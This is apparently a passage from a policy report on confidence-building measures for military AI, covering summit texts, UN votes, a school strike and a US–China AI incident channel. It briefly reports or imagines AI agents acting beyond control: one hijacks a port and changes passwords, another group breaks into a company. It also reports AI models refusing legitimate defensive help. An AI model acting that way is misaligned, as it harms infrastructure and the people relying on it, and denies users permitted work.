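Sharing test results would reduce some of this uncertainty, but it would also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit. If Northland disclosed that its boats often fail to detect low grey hulls at dusk, Southland would know when to approach and what colour to paint its own boats.

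These problems are serious for any agreement that depends on knowing what the software is, but an agreement about behaviour avoids many of them. If the rule is to stay 200 metres away, Southland does not need to know why a boat came within 50 metres. Northland can enforce the rule on its own boats with a short conventional program that overrides the learned model whenever another vessel comes too close. Engineers can check such a program much more thoroughly than a neural network, although it still depends on sensors to detect the other vessel.

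Governments can also share procedures instead of results. Shoker and colleagues suggest publishing minimum standards, or simply naming the officials who must approve a risky system. Navies could borrow the notice period in the 1972 agreement and announce a few days ahead when a software update will change how their boats behave at close range, without explaining how the update works. The rival could then be more careful for a while. Navies would probably resist giving this notice in a crisis, when they most want to fix faults quickly.

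The simplest response to a state that blames its software is to hold each state responsible for what its boats do, whatever the cause. Southland would then receive compensation without having to prove intent, and Northland would have a reason to test its boats properly. This would not deter a government willing to accept a few damaged boats in order to harass its rival.

### What states have adopted

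States have mostly adopted the measures that reveal the least. The US Defense Department has published its five principles and a directive on how it approves autonomous weapons. Many other countries have published defence strategies for AI. Puscas describes these as an early form of confidence-building, though they create no communication channel between adversaries. Governments have also endorsed political declarations on military AI, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

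Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University run a dialogue on AI and security, and UNIDIR (2026) discussed the dialogue's lessons with the Tsinghua team in February. Such talks are useful for trying out ideas because no participant can commit a government.

The measures closest to the 1972 agreement have made much less progress. In December 2025 the policy brief *Trust by Design?* was still calling for confidence-building measures between the United States and China on new military technology. In the exercises Afina describes, areas closed to autonomous systems were still only a suggestion. There has been little research on the subject either. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study an autonomous incidents agreement. One participant thought that people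 had spent more hours on confidence-building for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before.

Adopting a measure also does not guarantee that it works. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange yearly forms about their research, but Puscas notes that submissions have been few and inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff to complete the forms, and more lack the will to do so. Even innocent errors can do harm, because a form that contradicts public information looks like concealment. A register of military AI systems would probably have the same problems, and its entries would also go out of date whenever a system was updated.

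Extending the existing rules would be easier than negotiating a new treaty. In 1973, a year after signing the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union added a protocol that banned mock attacks on each other's non-military ships. A similar protocol could cover uncrewed boats and aircraft, starting with safe distances, a signal for lost contact and a rule on recovering wrecks. In 2017 Russia's deputy foreign minister named the 1972 agreement as one the two countries could refresh, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The war in Ukraine has made such talks much harder, but it has given both navies more reason to avoid an accident.

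## Summits and UN resolutions on military AI

Since 2023, governments have written principles for military AI at a series of summits and in the UN General Assembly. The principles cover all military uses, from logistics software to systems that pick targets, but none of the texts is legally binding. An incidents agreement would be narrower and more detailed, giving two rivals rules for close encounters.

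### What the summit texts ask of states

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where officials meet companies, researchers and campaign groups. The summits took place in The Hague in February 2023, in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each produced a document for governments to endorse. The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit and published the final version in November 2023.

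| | Call to Action (The Hague, 2023) | Political Declaration (US, 2023) | Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) | Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Warning against adopting AI without enough testing | Rigorous tests throughout a system's life, for defined uses | Further talks on test protocols | Tests as part of procurement, with certification where appropriate |
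| Oversight | Human oversight, allowing for limits of time and capacity | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Appropriate human involvement, and human control of nuclear decisions | Audit trails, incident reporting and a clear chain of command |
| Legal review | General reference to international law | Legal reviews or similar steps | Effective review procedures | Reviews of AI-enabled weapons and methods of warfare |
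| Sharing with other states | Lessons learned | Further talks among endorsing states | Good practice and lessons learned | Policies, review methods and possibly crisis channels |
| Endorsements | More than 50 states | 58 states by late 2024 | More than 60 states | 40 states by late February 2026 |

The US declaration gives the most detail on what armed forces should do internally. Endorsing states are to train operators against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, and to make sure they can switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. They are also to document how they built a system so that defence staff can audit it, though nobody outside the defence ministry gets the same access.

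REAIM's 2026 *Pathways to Action* is the most practical of the three summit documents. It says states should record which uses they have tested a system for, so that a commander does not quietly use it for something else. States should also involve the people who will operate a system in testing it, and name a senior official, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, to coordinate the work across government. The document also says that software that recommends actions to commanders should "support, not replace" human judgement.

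But much of the wording lets states opt out. They should "consider" risk assessments before deployment and share information on their policies "where consistent with national security". They should also consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, but a government that considered a crisis channel and decided against it would still have followed the text.

The 2026 text also leaves out nuclear weapons. In Seoul, states had agreed that it was crucial to keep human control over decisions to use them. An expert commission set up after the Hague summit then recommended making human control legally binding and creating a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean institute, notes that the A Coruña document includes none of these three proposals. The commentary calls this unsurprising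 because nuclear powers dislike conditions on their arsenals and most governments are wary of paying for new bodies.

### Why fewer than half the countries endorsed the 2026 text

Eighty-five states attended the A Coruña summit, and 40 had endorsed its outcome document three weeks later. The United States and China had both endorsed the document from the Hague summit. Of the two, only the United States endorsed the Seoul document, and neither endorsed the one from A Coruña.

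RSIS mainly blames timing and politics. The organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025, and it lost some momentum during the delay. By the time it took place, relations between Washington and Beijing had worsened and European governments were worried that the United States might annex Greenland, which made it harder to get a joint statement on any military issue.

The American refusal was predictable, because the United States had voted against a closely related UN resolution two months earlier. It probably also made refusing easier for other governments, since any that had endorsed the earlier texts partly to stand with Washington no longer had that reason.

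Some observers think the UN discussions drew states away from the summits. RSIS disagrees because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor both the summits and the UN resolutions and intend them to support each other. Even so, a small foreign ministry with only one diplomat working on military AI might prefer the forum where it has a vote.

The document's content seems a less likely explanation. The commitments on audit trails and incident reporting were new, and some armed forces may not have wanted to make them, but a state that had accepted the Seoul text would have found little else to object to. The figure of 40 may also have risen since February, because states can endorse such texts late.

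### The General Assembly's resolutions

Every member of the UN General Assembly has a vote and none has a veto, so a resolution can pass without the great powers' support. In resolution 79/239 (*UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain and implications for peace*, 2024), states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. They also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons.

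Only 31 states responded to the UN's request for submissions on military AI. A similar request about autonomous weapons drew responses from 73 states the year before, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They infer that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, or more capacity to deal with them. Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, open to all states.

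On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58, which scheduled a three-day exchange of views. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

The United States had supported the 2024 resolution. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US explanation that the new resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. This is far-fetched as a description of the resolution, since the meeting could not decide anything, but less so as a prediction, because Guterres had openly recommended a standing process and the meeting was a step towards one.

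Russia voted against both resolutions. It has argued for years that existing international law is enough for new weapons technology, and in November 2026 its foreign ministry called it "premature" to develop restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). That explains why Russia would oppose a treaty, but not a meeting. Russia nevertheless attended the meeting, which the United States did not.

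### The vote on nuclear command

On the same day, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025), which Mexico had proposed. It covers AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states have abolished nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a decision to use the weapons, and to tell other states, voluntarily, how they carry out those policies.

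This vote was much closer, at 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. A United Nations press release lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

The result looks odd because the United States, China, France and Britain had already said that humans would stay in control, and the resolution takes note of their statements. The wording may partly explain this. The American and Chinese pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the resolution covers the whole system of command, control and communications. A country that used AI to sort satellite images for signs of a missile launch, but let only its president order a response, would be keeping the pledge.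 Under the resolution, other states could still ask how well humans oversee the sorting.

The broader wording is better for safety, because a president who has ten minutes to decide and only a machine's false alarm to go on has little real control. But it calls for nuclear powers to discuss the most secret part of their forces, and they had an easy way to refuse.

### The Geneva exchange and the votes of autumn 2026

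The meeting scheduled by resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was open to every state, the Red Cross, companies, academics and campaign groups. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to write a factual summary for the Assembly, so delegates did not have to negotiate a text.

Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that many participants worried that software could shorten the time between spotting a target and striking it, leaving people less time to notice a mistake and allowing a fault to escalate a conflict without anyone intending it. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed anything binding. The participants reached no consensus, though they largely agreed to keep talking. South Korea's ambassador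 asked states to use the following months to think about what the Assembly could do next.

That autumn the UN adopted the Korean–Dutch resolution for the third year in a row, according to the Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The separate resolution on autonomous weapons got 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly had adopted its predecessor with 164 votes in December 2025, so support is broad but has stopped growing.

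The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, are older and have gone further. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The leading idea is a two-tier approach that would ban weapons nobody could use lawfully and limit the rest. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed, without success, opening negotiations on binding rules at the review conference in November. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Campaigners mainly blamed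 Russia and the United States.

### The strike on the school in Minab

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover software that suggests targets to a person who then approves them. The United States used such software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the US–Israeli air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the campaign hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

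Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

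These accounts could all be true. If an old record still listed the building as a military site, the software might have passed the record on as designed, and an officer might have approved the strike without knowing that it was out of date. Palantir could then fairly say that nothing had malfunctioned. The more important question is probably whether the software should have warned the officer about the age of the record.

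The value of human approval also depends on how much time reviewers have. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 100 officers each spent 12 hours checking them, each target would get 72 minutes of one officer's time, or about seven minutes if there were only ten officers. Planners may have prepared many of the targets in advance, which gives more time for checking but also more time for the records to become outdated. The public does not know how many people checked the targets or how long they took, so the statement that a human decided reveals little about how careful the checks were.

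The summit texts contain several commitments that bear on such a strike.

| Commitment | Had the United States endorsed it? | How it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Yes, in the Political Declaration | Very little, since a review examines a system and not each target |
| Rigorous testing for defined uses | Yes, in the Political Declaration | By showing whether the system flags old data when the pace is high |
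| Training against automation bias | Yes, in the Political Declaration | By making officers more likely to question a record |
| Audit trails and incident reporting | No, only in the 2026 text | By showing afterwards who saw which record and when |
| After-action reviews and investigations | No, only in the 2026 text, as something to consider | By establishing the cause |

The United States had thus accepted most of the commitments that could have prevented the strike, in a declaration it wrote. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still regards that declaration as its policy. Even if it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the armed forces followed it, because only defence staff can see the relevant test results and training records.

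Legal review has a further gap because lawyers normally review weapons, and Maven is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. The A Coruña text fits a targeting system better because it covers "means, and methods of warfare" enabled by AI. The United States did not endorse that text, but an American military lawyer could reasonably read the broader language of the Political Declaration as covering targeting systems too.

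None of the texts would have required the Pentagon to publish anything about Minab. States that endorsed the 2026 document agreed to share their methods for legal review and risk assessment, but not the results. Incident reporting could mean a report to a superior officer. A government could carry out every recommendation in the document, investigate thoroughly and keep the result secret.

The relevant binding rules are much older than the new summit and UN texts. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether the information comes from a scout or a computer. The new texts mostly describe procedures that would help armed forces obey that rule. They are more useful than they sound, but a state that already neglects the rule has little reason to adopt the procedures.

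### Whether texts that bind nobody are worth having

Supporters of non-binding texts can point out that these texts have quickly become more concrete. In 2023 states mostly agreed on principles. Three years later, 40 of them accepted a list that a defence ministry could turn into instructions, with audit trails, defined uses and a named official in charge. Officials writing a national policy will often start from a text their government has already endorsed. Buyers can also use the list. A small country importing a targeting system has little influence over the seller by itself, but if 40 governments ask for the same test records, companies will find it easier to supply them as standard.

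The great powers also remain involved in the subject. In the summer of 2026 UNIDIR opened a centre on AI, peace and security. Its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to pay for it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Russia and the United States were therefore helping to fund technical work on military AI, although they had voted against holding a meeting on it. In October the centre announced a forum on military AI and began work on voluntary guidelines for the companies that build these systems, but Geiss was vague about what the forum would do.

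Critics reply that the texts do not bind any of the countries that matter, and the American record supports this view. Between 2023 and 2024 the United States endorsed two summit texts, wrote a declaration and voted for a resolution. By early 2026 it had voted against the next resolution and declined to endorse the next summit text. This broke no obligation and had no visible consequences for the United States. China endorsed the Hague summit text but none since, and Russia has endorsed none at all. The countries most likely to use AI in a large war therefore have the fewest current commitments.

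The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) also gives reasons to doubt stand-alone texts. The board found that confidence-building measures tend to lose participants when they are not part of a broader framework, and that transparency alone is no longer enough to hold states to account. The summits fit this description rather well, since they have no secretariat or regular reports, and by late February nobody had said who would host a fourth. But the board also thought that where trust is low, progress may depend on small practical steps that work without a political agreement, and the better parts of the A Coruña text are steps of this kind.

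A binding treaty would not necessarily do better. The parties to the weapons convention can adopt one only if no state objects. Supporters could negotiate among themselves outside that forum, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and Bruun and colleagues list this as an option for autonomous weapons. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia decided to leave it. A treaty can still stigmatise a weapon among states that stay outside it, though this is harder with software that looks like an ordinary database and also has harmless uses.

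The critics are right about the great powers, at least for now, but that is a reason to change the texts rather than abandon them. The main thing the texts lack is a duty to report results. When a strike planned with AI kills a large number of civilians, states could promise to publish within six months what the investigation found about the software, the data and the time people had to check, leaving out what would help an enemy. Forty governments could adopt such a promise without waiting for the United States or Russia. The American allies among them could ask for the same information before connecting their forces to a system like Maven.

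## The US–China incident channel and the pledge of human control

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the military AI text from A Coruña, but in autumn 2026 they reached two understandings with each other. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, their presidents agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Official statements describe the channel in a few lines, and the public knows about the pledge mainly from a television interview.

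### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. One problem was that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two sides also had different aims, with the Americans seeing the talks as a specialised forum for managing risk and China seeing them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

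In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this point in their accounts of the meeting. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed two months later. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* attributes this mainly to how the American side had staffed the talks.

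The Trump administration showed little interest in talks with China on AI until spring 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a summit in Beijing that May, the presidents agreed to start a new round of talks. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that talking would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect also gives Beijing a good reason to say little in the talks.

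On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Six days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI, due to meet by November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that China's Foreign Ministry added that the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

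In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as well as alerts. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 in Miami.

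### How the two accounts differ

The American and Chinese accounts use different words, and some of the differences matter.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" when Xi speaks, "super intelligence" only when Trump does |
| September channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
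| Human control, November | Humans "involved" in military decisions | AI should always be "under human control" |
| Military use of AI, November | No "major" operation without a human | Not mentioned |

The American wording comes from Bessent's interview and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The fact sheet's wording is taken from quotations in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese wording for November comes from Xinhua's official readout of the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026).

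According to that readout, Xi told Trump that the two countries "should" (应当) communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. A later paragraph records both sides' agreement that the meeting had been constructive and that they would draw up an action plan for stable relations, but it does not mention AI. The readout therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent, and it does not mention the incident channel.

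Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on two things. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The two promises differ in how much they would prohibit. Many warships carry guns that can automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. Both navies would surely refuse a ban on machines taking "any" military decision, since it would rule out this automatic mode. Banning only autonomous "major" actions would allow it, and might also allow a drone to choose and attack a single truck.

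"Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who approves each target after a few seconds is still involved. The Lima statement was narrower but clearer, since it named one decision that humans must control. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the new pledge would work.

The evidence for "minimum guardrails" is even weaker. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, uses the phrase in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) but does not describe the guardrails. On the same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could reject global rules and still accept minimum guardrails with China,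 but until one of the governments publishes something about them, it is safer to assume that there is no agreement.

The two sides also disagree about where the talks should lead. Stan reports that after the September summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios repeated his objection to global governance and warned against letting the dialogue drift towards it. A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Before the summit, Trump had claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Hours later, Xi stood next to him and called for AI to stay under human control, as Roytburg describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

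An incident channel can work despite this disagreement, because warning the other side about a runaway agent does not commit either country to global rules. The channel does need some rules for its own use.

### What a working channel needs

Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The table gives one possible answer to each question.

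| Element | One workable rule | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | An AI system has disrupted essential services in the other country, or could soon do so, and its operator is unknown or has lost control | One side reports everything and the other reports nothing |
| Named offices | A duty desk in each capital, staffed day and night | The message waits in a minister's inbox |
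| Time limit | Acknowledge within one hour, and reply within six | Nobody can tell a slow answer from a refusal |
| Message format | A short written form in both languages, with times, effects and technical traces | Officials argue about translation |
| Withholding | The sender may hold back company names and intelligence sources, but must say that it has done so | The other side takes every gap for a lie |
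| Drills | A test message every week and a joint exercise twice a year | The first real message is also the first test |

The definition of an incident will probably take longest to agree. Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to start with basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. They may not need that term for an incident channel. A small model can shut down a port if someone connects it to the right system, so a definition based on harm and loss of control would be easier to agree and more useful than one based on model size.

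Choosing the offices is not simple. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which helped them reach a deal quickly, but a finance minister and a vice-premier who deals mainly with the economy are less suited to receiving a file of server addresses overnight. Washington is 13 hours behind Beijing in winter, so working hours in one capital fall mostly at night in the other. The desk that receives these files also has to belong to a permanent agency, or it may disappear with the next administration, as the Geneva talks did.

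Drills matter because they make contact routine. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, and its operators test it every hour. It has always carried text instead of speech, which gives both sides time to translate and think. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also want regular contact to begin before the first emergency.

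### An unknown agent in a port

Suppose that at 1 p.m. on Saturday 9 January 2027 (5 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing), the software that runs a container port in California starts sending cranes to the wrong containers. The port stops work. Its engineers find an AI agent in the system changing passwords faster than a person could. The agent works through rented servers in Singapore and Shenzhen, and its behaviour resembles that of a Chinese model that anyone can download.

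The resemblance proves very little, because a model's user may not come from the country that made it. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company, its staff turned to an open Chinese model for defence because the American models they tried had refused to help. The agent in the port could belong to the Chinese state, a criminal gang, a careless company in either country or the intelligence service of a third country.

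| Message | What the other side could check | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: the port has stopped and the agent is still active | Public ship-tracking data would show vessels waiting | Whether an AI agent caused it |
| Washington: the agent uses these servers and this file | Beijing could find who rents the servers in Shenzhen and search their logs | Who rents the ones in Singapore, without that country's help |
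| Beijing: no Chinese state body is involved | Washington could compare this with its own intelligence | Most of it, and it would not reveal what it knew |
| Beijing: a company in Hangzhou lost control of an agent and shut it down at 10.40 | Washington could see whether the attack stopped at 10.40 | Whether the company really lost control |

The last message is the most valuable because the port's own engineers can confirm part of it. If the agent stops at the stated minute, Beijing has shown that it found the right machine. It hasn't shown that the attack was an accident, since a government that ordered one could also end it on time. But the port works again, and Washington has some reason to wait before it retaliates.

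A reply of "we found nothing" would be the hardest to interpret, because an innocent government, a guilty one and one that hadn't looked would all give it. The form could reduce this problem by including a question about what the other side searched. An answer such as "We examined the logs of these four companies for these six hours" would be riskier to invent, because later evidence could prove it false.

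Suppose instead that an agent from an American laboratory stopped a port near Shanghai. Washington could warn Beijing only if the company noticed and told someone, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice a false police tip. California's SB 53 would not clearly require a report if nobody was hurt. The Chinese side seems to know this. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, says it has expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Most of the publicly known runaway agents in 2026 were American, partly because American companies disclose more. If that continues, Washington will send more incident reports through the channel than it receives, and some in Congress will ask why.

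### Calls that nobody answered

Earlier crisis lines between the United States and China give reason for doubt, and the equipment was seldom the problem. In 1998 the two countries opened a direct telephone link between their presidents. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which the United States government called a mistake, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for nearly a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, killing the Chinese pilot, and landed on Hainan island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone senior in Beijing.

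The two defence ministries got their own direct telephone line in 2008. When an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day, and China declined. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a call. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China had called off several sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea.

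In 2001 Chinese officials may not have had permission to speak before their leaders had decided what had happened. In 2022 and 2023 their silence seems to have been a protest that Beijing wanted Washington to notice. American and Soviet naval officers, by contrast, kept meeting under their 1972 agreement even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

A duty desk with a standing order to acknowledge every message within an hour would help when officers stay silent because they lack permission to reply. It would do less to prevent deliberate silence, since a government that wants to show anger can order its desk not to respond. But both sides would then understand that a missed deadline was deliberate, and wouldn't have to guess the reason during a crisis.

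An AI incident may also be easier to discuss than one involving a balloon or a spy plane. In those cases, both sides knew who owned the aircraft and argued about blame. If an AI agent's origin is unknown, both governments might want to find out who is responsible, because either could be the next victim. That incentive weakens if one government suspects its own military.

### Chip controls in the same week

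The United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times. It wants to slow China's progress in AI, above all for military use. In November 2026 the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and Bessent said they had ordered few of them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, according to AsiaOne. The new restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies had been renting computing power from chips they could not import.

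A day earlier the State Department had published the list of countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to protect the AI supply chain. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Financial Times's first list, repeated in InternetUA's *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), left out Singapore. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

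The signatories promise to protect sensitive technology and the infrastructure behind it, including ports, energy and communications. They also plan five working groups. They have not agreed on a common list of controlled goods or on binding export limits, so for now the declaration changes less than the Commerce Department's rule. 观察者网 reports that some EU members worry the declaration's terms are broad enough to limit their own technology policy.

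China objected mildly. On 16 November a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles in AI. Asked whether the declaration would affect the coming summit, she said only that the two sides were in touch about it, according to 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). The state-run press was harsher after the summit. 张梦然 (2026), in *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势*, a commentary in China's official science daily, accused Washington of turning the supply chain into a tool of strategic competition.

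### Whether controls and confidence-building can coexist

So far, export controls have not stopped the United States and China from talking. Their presidents met three days after the new chip rule, and the Chinese readout called the meeting positive. The Cold War offers a longer precedent. From 1949 until after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology through a committee called CoCom. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed their naval agreement while these controls were in force. Bessent also separates risk reduction from rivalry, saying that keeping a human in charge of major operations has "nothing to do with competition".

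There is reason to expect more friction this time. Loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg, and if Beijing gets nothing, it may withhold the channel, as it withheld military talks in 2022.

The new rule on rented chips also discourages honest reporting. If the Hangzhou company that lost control of its agent was running it on Nvidia chips in a data centre in Malaysia, a truthful report would give the Commerce Department evidence against the company and the firm that rented it the chips. The company would therefore have a strong reason to hide the incident from its own government, and the government would have a strong reason to hide it from Washington.

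Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots who kept quiet about near misses. The United States now waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them promptly. The two governments could likewise agree not to use messages sent through the channel as evidence in export cases, while leaving investigators free to build a case from other sources. American officials would dislike having to ignore an admission, but without such a rule they would probably receive fewer of them.

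Export controls will do more damage to the exchange of testing practices that Bessent announced than to incident alerts. An alert needs only a few facts about one event, and most of them are soon out of date. But a country that seriously discusses how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking reveals what its own models can do, which is close to what the controls are meant to protect. The controls may also make any later agreement harder to check, because they encourage China to build more of its own chips, which are harder for outsiders to count.

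The incident channel is therefore the part most likely to survive the US–China rivalry, provided it stays small. When Trump and Xi meet in Miami, they could name the two offices and set the one-hour limit without either country giving up chips or secrets.

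## Competition authorities and concentration in the AI industry

The United States and China are negotiating about an industry that a few companies run. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and three American firms own much of the cloud computing capacity that developers rent. In July 2024 the competition authorities of the United States, the EU and Britain issued a joint statement on how such firms could stifle competition in AI. The statement gave the authorities no new powers, and three of its four signatories left office within about six months.

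### The joint statement of July 2024

The *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) warned that a few firms could control what developers need: specialised chips, computing power, large amounts of data and expert staff. In a chip shortage, for example, a chipmaker with its own AI models could supply its own engineers first. Margrethe Vestager signed the statement for the European Commission, Sarah Cardell for Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Jonathan Kanter for the US Justice Department and Lina Khan for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

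They also worried that companies with power in older digital markets would extend it to AI. A firm that controls a phone's operating system can make its own assistant the default, and most people never change it. Large firms could also use investments and partnerships to steer a promising rival without buying it.

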